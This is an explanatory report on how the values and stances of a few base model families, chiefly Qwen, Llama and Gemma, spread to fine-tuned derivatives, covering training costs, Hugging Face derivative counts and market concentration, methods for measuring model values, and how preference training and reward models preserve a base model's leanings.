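# How the values of a few base models spread to the AI models built on them

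## What are base models, and what does it mean to say they have values?

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many uses, from chatbots to coding assistants. Training a competitive one from scratch costs millions of dollars, or hundreds of millions at the frontier. Adapting an existing one often costs a few thousand dollars or less, so most developers do that instead. A model's weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. These developers take the weights of someone else's model and train them a little further. The model they start from is the base model, and the result is a derivative. Developers release their models in families, such as Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma.

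A derivative inherits more than skill with language. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) lists five inheritances: what the model knows, how it splits text into pieces, its cultural defaults and opinions, the training data it has memorised, and the licence. Câmara also argues that most language models in use outside the United States and China descend from a small number of families, including most of those launched as "national" or "sovereign". The paper gives no count, and Câmara founded a company that builds a rival design, so this claim is closer to a hypothesis than a finding. Opinions are among the harder inheritances to check. Unlike reading a licence, finding out where a model stands on immigration, and whether it got that stance from its base model, requires an agreed way of measuring.

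### From raw text to an assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model reads trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words), predicts each next token, and adjusts its weights whenever it predicts badly. A model that has only been pretrained is good at continuing text but unreliable at answering questions, because a question on the web is as likely to precede another question as an answer. Any opinions it leans towards come from the mix of text it read.

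Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model example prompts with good answers, and training raises the probability that the model gives to those answers. Preference optimisation usually follows. Here people, or other models, have compared pairs of answers to the same prompt, and training moves the model towards the preferred ones. In the older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), developers first train a reward model to score answers, and then train the main model to make this quantity as large as possible on average:

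$$r(x,y) - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y|x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big)$$

The first term is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The second measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, which is the model before this stage, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns directly from the pairs, without a separate reward model, but it still scores each answer against the reference model. Both methods therefore tend to keep the model close to its starting point, which matters a good deal when that starting point is another company's model.

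Outside developers go through the same stages with their own data. They may retrain all the weights, or use LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. They also merge and compress models. An early example of an adapted model is BLOOMZ, which is the pretrained model BLOOM fine-tuned on a collection of instructions. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) used BLOOMZ to illustrate the common adaptation process when it began mapping dependencies between models.

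BLOOM was a purely pretrained model, but many derivatives now start from models that have already had further training. One example is DeepScaleR, a small mathematics model that *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists among its DeepSeek-based baselines. Alibaba pretrained a Qwen model, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek then fine-tuned on reasoning text generated by its own R1 model. DeepSeek released the result, and the DeepScaleR team used it as their starting point.

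When the base model is already an assistant, the models built on it inherit the effects of its training data and also its developers' decisions about which requests to refuse, whether to take sides on abortion, and how much to agree with the user. *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models* (Chen, Raj and colleagues, 2024) traces many downstream weaknesses, including "value misalignment", to pretraining data. But *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found that supervised fine-tuning mostly sets the stances it measured. Developers don't choose all of these stances deliberately. They may pick a fine-tuning dataset because it teaches the model to follow instructions, and the model may also pick up the opinions in it.

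Post-training is also growing. Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI used ten times as much computing power on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. The research group Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had focused on post-training. Much of the extra computing goes into training models to solve hard problems, so a tenfold increase in computing doesn't mean a tenfold increase in attention to values.

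### What it costs, and who can pay

Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about $490 million at rental prices. The estimate relies on vague public statements by xAI. It also includes reinforcement learning, so pretraining alone cost less, by an unknown amount. Costs seem to have stayed at that order of magnitude since then. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's cost data up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023.

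Even that understates the full cost of developing a model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared spending on the final runs behind released models with companies' total spending on computing for research, which also covers experiments, synthetic data and abandoned models. Final runs made up 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent in 2024. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they made up 22.6% of $141 million and 12.3% of $216 million over roughly a year, or around $30 million each. A newcomer that copies what already works could skip some of the experiments, but three companies are too few to estimate how much that would save.

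Pretraining costs far less below the frontier. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI spent about $2.75 million and 56 days on 1,024 H100s to make its open 32-billion-parameter model, with about 47 days for pretraining and nine for post-training. The same paper cites $5.576 million for DeepSeek V3. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) puts the full cost of making a 6.9-billion-parameter model at about $35,000, which a university group could afford. The barrier is therefore pretraining a model good enough that a developer would rather use it than download Qwen.

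Fine-tuning costs far less than pretraining. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* puts the price of an H100-hour at $2.49 in April 2026. At that price, one 1,536-hour reinforcement-learning run on a 4-billion-parameter model costs about $3,800. DeepScaleR's makers reported about $4,500 for theirs. Preference optimisation can be cheaper. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), a series of DPO experiments on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model took 169 H100-hours with one common dataset and 1,578 with another. Those totals come to roughly $420 and $3,900 for the full series, so a single run cost less. A typical fine-tune of a small or medium model therefore costs from the low hundreds of dollars to a few thousand in computing alone, around a thousandth of what Olmo 3 cost and a hundred-thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. Fine-tuning data also costs little compared with pretraining.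 *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) estimates about $26,000 to pretrain a 4-billion-parameter model and about $100 to replace the 500,000 examples used to fine-tune it.

The number of organisations that pretrain large models depends on which models are counted. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models, from a dozen developers, trained with at least $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, about half of its estimate for GPT-4. It could not rule out that another 22 models had also reached that threshold. The number has almost certainly risen since, because that much computing gets cheaper every year. Using a looser standard, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 "notable" models for 2025 and charts 20 organisations behind them, from OpenAI with 19 down to several with one. A fair estimate is that between a dozen and a few dozen organisations pretrain models that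 others might want to build on, but not all of those models are available to build on. Developers offered 45 of the 95 only through an online interface, which lets customers use a model without holding its weights.

### Measuring a model's values

In this report, a model's values are the positions and priorities it shows when a question calls for judgement as well as facts. "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" is such a question, while "What is the current immigration rate?" has a factual answer. Researchers can measure how a model answers questions that call for judgement. Calling these positions and priorities "values" doesn't imply that the model has convictions or an inner life.

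Researchers could in principle try to infer a model's values from its training data, but developers rarely publish enough for this, so researchers have to rely on the model's answers instead. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023) scored ten major developers, and their average on questions about data was 20%. Stanford HAI reports that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without their training code.

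Bhatia and colleagues give a definition that works for this. For a topic $T$ and a stance $s$ (support, neutral or oppose), the estimate of a model's value is

$$V_s(T) = \frac{1}{nm} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{m} P(s \mid x_i, y_{ij})$$

The team measured a model's stance on a topic by having it write $m$ answers $y_{ij}$ to each of $n$ prompts $x_i$, estimating the probability that each answer supports, opposes or stays neutral on the topic, and averaging these estimates. This gives three probabilities that add up to one. The team selected 550 prompts that called for judgement, 50 on each of 11 topics, from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts by people in 75 countries. Each model wrote five answers to every prompt, and GPT-4o classified them. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o's classifications 92% of the time.

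A made-up example with two prompts and two answers to each shows the arithmetic. On the first prompt, about closing the borders, the classifier gives one answer a 0.80 probability of supporting immigration, 0.15 of neutrality and 0.05 of opposition, and gives the other 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. The two answers average 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. On the second prompt, about whether employers should hire citizens first, the answers are more neutral, averaging 0.15, 0.70 and 0.15. The model's value on immigration is the average across the two prompts, which is 0.425 support, 0.475 neutral and 0.10 oppose. If a model built on this one scores 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10 on the same prompts, further training has moved 0.225 of probability from support to neutrality.

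Averaging can give a model that welcomes skilled workers but opposes asylum the same three numbers as one that wavers on both. The measure also doesn't capture how a model behaves when it acts on a user's behalf instead of discussing a topic. But it does make models comparable, which a claim about inheritance requires at a minimum.

### When the wording changes the answer

Critics of survey-based research on models object that a model's answers may reflect the form of the question more than any stable position. There is plenty of evidence for this, most of it from multiple-choice surveys. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) found that rewording the prompts in three ways left most outcomes unchanged, but reordering the answer options led all six models to choose substantially different ones. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using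 Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) put World Values Survey questions to models in three languages. The results depended significantly on whether a model reasoned before answering, and on whether it gave its most likely answer or a random draw from its likely ones. Such choices can lead a researcher to overestimate or underestimate how closely a model resembles human respondents.

People are sensitive to question order and framing too, as *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) points out. Comparing a base model with its derivative doesn't always cancel out the problem, as it would if a habit of favouring the first option distorted both scores equally. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained models on different mixtures of opinions and tested them with five versions of the prompt. Training still tended to amplify values under several versions. But reversing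 the order of the options changed the direction of the mixture's measured effect in most cases, so testing only one order could have given the wrong direction.

Researchers deal with this in a few ways. The simplest is to ask the same question many times. *QSTN* (2025) describes a tool that shuffles questions and answer options, swaps labels such as A/B/C for 1/2/3, and removes the "don't know" option. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) recommends reporting the consistency of the answers alongside the score, and separating changes of format from changes of meaning because the two reveal different failures. Libovický adds a check on whether a model's answers to different questions are consistent with each other in the way a person's are.

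Bhatia and colleagues let the model write freely instead of choosing from a list of answers. The order of the options therefore can't affect the result, but the result depends on the classifier that labels the responses. Free writing still seems better for studying inheritance, because it is closer to how people use these models. A multiple-choice result from a single prompt format is weak evidence, but a gap between two models that persists after reordering the options and rewording the questions is decent evidence that they differ.

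### What the influence depends on

A base model's values can spread to other models in two ways. A derivative starts from the base model's weights and keeps whatever stances its own training does not overwrite. A model that does not start from those weights can also acquire stances by training on text that the base model generated.

How far one family's values spread through the first channel depends on four quantities: the family's share of all derivatives, retention (how much of what is distinctive in its values survives further training), how often developers change base model, and how much the families differ. Multiplying the first two gives the share of all derivatives that keep the family's distinctive values. For example, if 60% of derivatives come from one family and its distinctive stance on some topic survives in half of them, then 30% of all derivatives (0.6 × 0.5) have that stance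 because of a single decision by one company.

"Survives in half of them" is a simplification, because a derivative can also partly keep its base model's values. Suppose a base model supports immigration with probability 0.60, other families average 0.30, and each of the base model's derivatives supports it with probability 0.45. Each derivative has kept half of the gap. The average effect across the derivatives is the same as if half of them had kept the whole gap and the other half had kept none, but no derivative matches the base model.

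The other two quantities determine how long this lasts and whether anyone could escape it. If developers choose afresh for every project, the 30% may shrink as soon as a better model family appears. But if the new family supports immigration with probability 0.58, developers who switch to it will get almost the same answers from a different supplier. A developer can be tied to a supplier without being stuck with a set of values, or the reverse.

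If every family were at 0.60, none would have a distinctive stance, and multiplying share by retention would give each an influence of zero, even if every derivative leaned the same way.

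## How few base models does the ecosystem rest on?

Developers publish most open models on one website, Hugging Face, and usually name the model they started from. Researchers can therefore estimate each family's share of derivatives, one of the four quantities on which its influence depends. Between mid-2025 and early 2026, Alibaba's Qwen accounted for between 40% and 69% of new language-model derivatives, depending on the months counted. Across all kinds of model and all years, its share is closer to a third. These figures leave out models that companies keep private and closed models, which customers can use only through an online interface (an API).

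### How researchers count derivatives

A model's page on Hugging Face can carry a "base_model" tag naming its parent. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) used these tags to track what developers build on about 1,500 of the main language models released since ChatGPT. They counted only derivatives that had more than five downloads and whose parent was on that list. They excluded copies that merely convert a model into a format for running on a personal computer, such as GGUF or MLX. Popular small models attract many such copies, which involve no further training.

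These filters work well for counting developers' choices but slightly less well for studying values, because a converted copy should keep roughly the original's values and may reach more people than any fine-tune does. The download threshold is also low enough to let junk through. Lambert and Brand attribute most of a June 2024 jump in Qwen's share to spam.

A tag names only the parent, which may itself be a derivative. DeepScaleR has a DeepSeek parent and a Qwen grandparent, so it could count towards either family's total. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, treat both choices as valid. Some of their analyses use "recursive attribution", which credits each derivative to its original base model.

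Suppose that 60 of 100 derivatives start from Qwen models, 10 from a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, and 30 from Llama. Qwen's share is 60% if we count each derivative's direct parent, and 70% if we count its original base model. Which figure is better for studying values depends on how DeepSeek changed the model. If its training overwrote Qwen's stance on some topic, the ten derivatives inherit DeepSeek's stance, and crediting Qwen exaggerates its influence. If DeepSeek only taught the model to reason about mathematics, Qwen's stance may be unchanged.

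### Qwen's share in 2026

In February 2026, 69% of new derivatives in Lambert and Brand's data started from a Qwen model and 11% from one of Meta's Llama models. Two years earlier, Qwen's share was 1%. February may have been unusual, because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month and new releases tend to prompt a burst of fine-tuning. Lambert and Brand describe a steadier pattern from May 2025 to March 2026, with Qwen at 40% or more and growing slowly, Llama and Google's Gemma at about 10% each, and Mistral, DeepSeek and many smaller developers sharing the rest.

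Hugging Face's own counts add up all years and cover every kind of model, including image generators and speech recognisers. Its August 2026 report, which Constellation Research quotes, put Qwen at 151,448 derivatives and Google at 82,506. Qwen's total was 2.6 times Meta's and 4.7 times that of the Llama models alone, which implies roughly 58,000 derivatives for Meta and 32,000 for Llama. Developers had been adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day and seem to have roughly kept up that pace, since Qwen's total had passed 170,000 by the end of November, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the platform's autumn report.

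Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives (Fortune, 2026). TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* compares the company's figures with Hugging Face's and finds a similar gap in downloads, which Alibaba puts at 3 billion and Hugging Face at 2.045 billion. Alibaba also distributes models through its own platform, ModelScope, which might explain some of the difference. Hugging Face's figures are safer to use because outsiders can check them. Alibaba is clearly first by that count, since Google had 418 million downloads in 2026 and Meta had 227 million.

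Qwen's lead looks smaller when derivatives are broken down by type. In a table that Hugging Face published around June 2026, 70% of Qwen's 134,553 derivatives were adapters made with LoRA or similar methods. Among ordinary fine-tunes, Google led with about 35,700, followed by Meta with 33,100 and Qwen with 28,900, when each company's accounts are combined. But many of the Google and Meta fine-tunes probably start from older models for classifying text or recognising speech, which don't express views on topics like immigration that a fine-tune could inherit.

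Other Chinese model families also serve as foundations. Hugging Face's summer report found that most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters from the first seven months of 2026 started from Chinese models. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese financial news article, these include format conversions, adaptations to particular chips, and quantised copies, which store each weight less precisely to save memory, not just fine-tunes. The two American companies with the most new models were the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, with over 200 each, and AMD released no original base model above 100 billion parameters.

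Only a few large American models in that period were original, among them Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 series and Arcee AI's Trinity-Large. The finding is good evidence that few American organisations pretrain open models at this scale, but much weaker evidence that American companies mostly sell products built on Chinese models, because a chipmaker may convert a model just to show how fast it runs on the company's hardware.

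### Two suppliers or six?

Economists often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared shares $s_i$ of all suppliers:

$$\mathrm{HHI} = \sum_i s_i^2$$

The HHI runs from near 0, for many tiny suppliers, to 1, for a monopoly. One divided by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. For example, four suppliers with 25% each score 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and 1/0.25 = 4.

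The HHI for February 2026 lies between 0.49 and 0.53, equivalent to about two equal suppliers. Qwen contributes 0.69² = 0.476 and Llama 0.11² = 0.012, for a total of 0.488. The other 20% adds almost nothing if it is split among hundreds of small developers, and 0.2² = 0.04 if one developer holds it all. Lambert and Brand's regional shares lower the upper limit to 0.51. Chinese developers had 70% of new derivatives and European ones 4%, so an American developer other than Meta could have had at most about 15%.

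The steadier shares of 40%, 10% and 10% give an HHI of 0.16 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.18 if the remaining 40% is split among many small developers. That is equivalent to between five and six equal suppliers. If four more developers had just under 10% each, the HHI would be closer to 0.22, equivalent to between four and five. Under the US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated when its HHI is above 0.18. The February figure is far above that threshold, and the steadier one is right at it.

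Because the shares are squared, the largest one accounts for almost all of the total. Qwen alone contributes 0.476 of February's 0.488, so whether the ecosystem rests on the equivalent of two suppliers or six depends on whether Qwen's share is closer to 69% or 40%.

The calculation also counts all Qwen models as one. Hugging Face's June table lists 271 Qwen models that have derivatives, from several generations and in many sizes. If Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 take different stances on a topic, two developers who both build on Qwen may end up with models that inherit different values, and the HHI would then overstate how uniform the inheritance is.

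### Why the measures disagree

Estimates differ partly because some count new derivatives and others count all derivatives ever made. A family that became popular recently has a larger share of this month's derivatives than of the all-time total. Old models also stay high in the download rankings for a long time. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), no model from 2026 had made the top 25 by August.

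Longpre and colleagues did more than most to deal with this. They used Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025, which cover 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models after filtering. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. For many of their results, they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because automated software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses. For instance, the automated tests for vLLM, a program for running language models, download a small model called OPT-125M.

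Measured this way, concentration started high, with Google, Meta and OpenAI taking 40–60% of downloads before late 2022. It then fell steeply as image generators such as Stable Diffusion drew in thousands of hobbyists, and began to rise again in 2025. But DeepSeek and Qwen together had only 14% of downloads of the newest models, those from August 2024 to August 2025. The largest account, with 16%, was the LM Studio community, which repackages other developers' models so that they run more efficiently. Repackagers of this kind together had over 22%. None of those downloads count for the developers who trained the models unless researchers credit them to the original models.

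| What is counted | Period | Largest supplier | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New language-model derivatives | February 2026 | Qwen | 69% | Lambert and Brand |
| Language-model downloads, cumulative | to March 2026 | Qwen | 46% | Lambert and Brand |
| Derivatives of all model types, top 20 organisations | to about June 2026 | Qwen | 32% | Hugging Face |
| Downloads of new models of all types | August 2024 to August 2025 | LM Studio community | 16% | Longpre and colleagues |
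| Text generated by leading open models on OpenRouter | January 2026 | DeepSeek | 31% | Lambert and Brand |

Estimates of download share can differ widely even within one research project. In the paper by Longpre and colleagues, Chinese developers account for 17.1% of downloads of new models, but a chart in The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*, which covers the same project, puts their share at 44.2%. The chart presumably uses raw counts, because its figure of 2.7 billion downloads for China is higher than the paper's filtered total for all countries. Any share of downloads is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers removed repeated and automatic ones.

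Shares also vary with model size. Small models are cheap to run and fine-tune, and Alibaba offers many of them in its Qwen family. In Lambert and Brand's data, Qwen has 44% of downloads among models below 10 billion parameters, while DeepSeek has 47% among those above 250 billion. People who want the best answers tend to use large models without fine-tuning them. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, DeepSeek generated 31% of the text from leading open models in January 2026, and a month-old model from Xiaomi generated 27%. Llama accounted for 11% of new derivatives in February 2026, but its share on OpenRouter had been zero since August 2025.

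New language-model derivatives are the best evidence of what developers are building on, so two to six suppliers is the most useful range.

The main weakness of counting derivatives is that it gives a hobbyist's experiment the same weight as a widely used assistant. 华尔街见闻, citing the summer report, reports that 1.5% of the models on Hugging Face received 99.2% of the downloads in the first seven months of 2026, and that 85.6% had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads.

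### What the family trees look like

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the links between 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. The tree under Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, contains 147 models across five generations. Granite 3.1 has eighteen direct descendants, of which thirteen are quantised copies and five are fine-tunes. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, have descendants of their own.

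Five generations is unusually deep. Laufer and colleagues found 191,072 fine-tuned models with a recorded parent, but only 40,922 also had a recorded grandparent. Going by the tags, about four in five fine-tunes are one step from the top of their tree, so the base model's values have passed through only one developer's training.

The team also measured how traits change from parent models to the models fine-tuned from them, by comparing the wording of each model's metadata (its licence, languages, task and other tags). Models from the same family tree were much more alike than random pairs. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. If the changes were random, each would resemble the parent more, so developers must be changing their models in similar directions.

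About 15% of derivatives had a different licence from their parent, and the changes were mostly from restrictive licences, such as Gemma's and Llama's, to permissive ones, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT. Some of these changes may break the original terms, since Gemma's licence requires developers to pass its conditions on. Large base models tend to list many languages, while their derivatives list one or a few, most often English. The growing number of Chinese base models had not led to a similar shift towards Chinese. Derivatives also have shorter descriptions, on average about half as long as their parents'.

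The drift towards English may not reflect a change in what the models can do, because uploaders fill in the language labels, and a model whose page lists only English may still answer well in Chinese. The similarity between siblings is more relevant to values. If many developers fine-tune on similar data, their models could end up with a shared stance that the base model never had. Someone who looked only at the derivatives might then think they had inherited it, so a study of retention has to measure the base model as well.

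### What the counts miss

Closed models are the biggest gap. 龙 reports in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* that open models handled nearly a third of AI requests in June 2026 on Vercel, a platform for web developers, which leaves about two thirds for closed ones. Longpre and colleagues cite a November 2025 estimate by Nagle and Yue that closed models had 80% of use and 95% of revenue. The two usage figures come from different sources, so they don't show that the closed share fell. The Vercel figure leaves out people who talk to ChatGPT directly, so the closed share of all AI use is probably higher than two thirds.

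If open models handle a third of requests, and Qwen's share of open-model use matched its share of derivatives, Qwen and its derivatives would handle 13% of all requests at a share of 40% and 23% at a share of 69%. These are rough guesses at best, because the two shares can differ widely, as Llama's absence from OpenRouter's leading models shows. A developer who builds an application on a closed model usually doesn't change its weights, so users get roughly the values the provider set, apart from any instructions the developer adds. The few companies that sell closed models may therefore spread their values more widely than Alibaba does, even though they don't appear in any count of derivatives.

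Private derivatives are also missing from these counts. A company that downloads Qwen once, fine-tunes it and installs the result on a thousand servers adds one download and no public derivative. Half of the Fortune 500 keep private or open models on Hugging Face, according to 龙, but nobody outside these companies knows which base models the private ones are built on.

The derivative counts also include a growing amount of activity that no person directed in detail. 凤凰网 reports that software identifying itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face in September 2026. If agents pick a base model by default, or because it appears in most tutorials, the counts could keep rising for a model family that few people deliberately choose.

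Some developers don't disclose their base model, perhaps to avoid its licence terms or to present the new model as their own or their country's achievement. Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators to trace the ancestry of 2,875 heavily downloaded models, because the metadata often left it out. Training records rarely help, since none of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with a full data recipe.

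Where the weights are public, investigators can compare them directly. Models that different teams train from scratch start from different random numbers, so their weights match no better than chance. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a derivative's weights stay strongly correlated with its base's. A developer can disguise this by reordering the model's internal units, which doesn't change its answers, so a careful test uses quantities that reordering doesn't affect. Investigators can also get a hint from the weights about which of two related models came first. Laufer and colleagues cite work by Sclocchi and colleagues in which models with larger weights tended to be higher up the family tree.

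With a closed model, investigators can examine only its answers. They can look at how it splits text into tokens, which unusual phrases it uses often, or which company it names when asked who made it. This is weaker evidence, because a model trained on text that Qwen generated may call itself Qwen without containing any of Qwen's weights.

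## How much of a base model's values remains after further training?

In experiments so far, further training has removed anywhere from none to nearly all of the difference between models with different values. Values from pretraining usually last longer than values added afterwards. Most of the evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so it is a poor guide to frontier models. It is a reasonable guide to public derivatives, which tend to be small because small models are the cheapest to fine-tune.

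### Why preference training preserves the starting point

PPO's trade-off between a higher reward and the penalty for leaving the reference model, weighted by $\beta$, has an exact solution. If training reached the best possible balance, the model would answer prompt $x$ with $y$ with probability

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x) \, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

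This is the reference model's probability for the answer, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. DPO is designed to reach the same solution. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent formula in which $\beta$ multiplies the reward, so a large $\beta$ there means a weak penalty.

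Suppose two base models can answer the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" only with "love" or "freedom". Model A gives "love" a probability of 0.2, and model B gives it 0.8. A developer trains both with a reward model that scores "love" one point higher, and sets $\beta$ to 1. The factor for "love" is then $e^1 \approx 2.72$ times the factor for "freedom". Model A's relative weights become 0.2 × 2.72 ≈ 0.54 for "love" and 0.8 for "freedom", which makes the probability of "love" 0.40. Model B's become 0.8 × 2.72 ≈ 2.17 and 0.2, which makes it 0.92. Training narrows the gap between the models from 0.60 to 0.51, so 85% of it remains.

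With a much weaker penalty, $\beta = 0.2$, the factor is $e^5 \approx 148$. Model A then outputs "love" with probability 0.974 and model B with probability 0.998. Only 4% of the original gap in probability remains, because training has pushed both models close to certainty. But model B's odds of outputting "love" were 16 times model A's before training (4 to 1 compared with 1 to 4), and they are still 16 times as high after training with either penalty.

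If the reward model scores both answers equally, the factors cancel and each model keeps exactly the preference it had. I expect this to matter for many political and moral questions, because preference data often compares answers on helpfulness, accuracy or harmlessness.

Real training only approximates this solution, and developers usually stop well before reaching it. When developers run DPO after supervised fine-tuning, they normally use the fine-tuned model as the reference instead of the original base model, so the penalty keeps the model close to whatever stances it has by then. Supervised fine-tuning has no such penalty, which fits Bhatia and colleagues' finding that this stage sets most of a model's stances.

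### Reward models have base models too

Developers usually make a reward model by taking an existing language model and training it to output a score instead of text. A base model can therefore affect the result of further training both as the reference model and through the rewards.

Christian and colleagues looked for this in ten leading open reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. They wrote 54 variations on a question that asked for a one-word answer. Half asked for the best or greatest thing, and half asked for the worst. The possible answers came from a list psychologists had compiled, with words about agency (individual goals, as in "freedom" and "success") and communion (relationships, as in "love" and "family"). Each reward model scored the words, and the team ranked them by score and compared the typical ranks of agency and communion words.

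When asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when they were asked for the worst thing. The effect size, Cohen's $d$, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results, was 0.40 to 0.43. If the results followed a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.4 would mean that a random result from the higher group would be higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the two groups' results overlap a lot.

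The difference is clearer among the highest-scoring answers. For Gemma-based models, an average of five of the top ten were communion words and none were agency words. For Llama-based models, an average of 3.7 were communion words and 2.3 were agency words. Training with either kind of reward model would still often favor words like "love" and "harmony", but only the Llama-based kind would often favor words like "freedom".

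The reversal on negative questions matters because a reward model that scored "freedom" highly regardless of the question would rank it the same way both times. The reward models do seem to have scored some other values this way. On a second word list, the Gemma-based models ranked loyalty and sanctity words higher, and the Llama-based models ranked authority words higher, whether the question asked for the best or the worst thing. Those differences may reflect a tendency to score certain words highly more than an assessment of what is good.

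Developers choose their own training data, so the ten models could differ for reasons unrelated to Llama and Gemma. An earlier study by Christian and colleagues partly addresses this concern, because it included two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "love", while the one built on Llama gave its highest scores to versions of "freedom".

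The split also appears before any reward training. The team measured how likely Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B were to produce each word, and found the same pattern in the post-trained versions and in the versions that had only been through pretraining. They also rearranged the formula to work out what reward would turn one model into another:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y|x)}{\pi_1(y|x)} + c(x)$$

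Here $\pi_1$ is the starting model, $\pi_2$ is the target, and $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. The raw formula gives extreme values to words that neither model would produce, so the team gave more weight to likely words. With Gemma as the starting model and Llama as the target, "freedom" had the highest reward of any word and "love" had the lowest. "Freedom" had a higher reward than "love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap tended to widen with model size.

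### How much preference data it takes to close the gap

Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical data and settings, to see how long the difference lasts. In a run on about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start. It narrowed as the Llama-based model came to score words like "families" higher and the Gemma-based model did the same for words like "choice". The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, but some of the gap remained.

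The team then varied the amount of data, using 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a different collection. The gap narrowed with more data and closed at roughly 100,000 pairs. The choice of collection made little difference.

Well-funded developers can easily use more than 100,000 pairs. The post-training recipe in *Alignment Pretraining*, for instance, uses 270,000. But when Christian and colleagues added a reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B, it favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma's did, and the gap between it and the others had not closed after 106,000 pairs. In the 77,000-pair run, the gap may have grown. This was an exploratory test of one small model, but it is the most important result to replicate because Qwen is the family with the most new derivatives.

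The gap was also large in two reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Their method includes a term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its leanings too. We therefore can't tell from this result whether ordinary training on 630,000 pairs would close the gap.

The 100,000 figure has several limitations. Christian and colleagues' own reward models had only 2 or 3 billion parameters and were trained with LoRA, which may change a model less than retraining all the weights. The team tracked a single contrast, agency against communion, and other values might need more or less data. Nearly all the answers were one word, although the earlier study found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens. The team also didn't use these reward models to train assistants, so the effect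 on what users would read is inferred from the scores.

### Training different models on the same data

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, tracked how language models trade off values during preference training. They used scenarios from research on politeness. In one, somebody has baked a cake, and a speaker who thinks it deserves one star out of five has to choose among eight descriptions of it. They estimated from many such choices how much weight the model gives to being informative, being kind, and appearing to balance the two.

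One team trained the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two preference datasets, using both DPO and PPO, for eight combinations. The weight the models put on different values changed most in the first quarter of training. UltraFeedback, which rewards truthfulness and following instructions, made both models put more weight on information, while Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data made both put more weight on kindness. But Qwen still weighted information more heavily than Llama did with every dataset and method.

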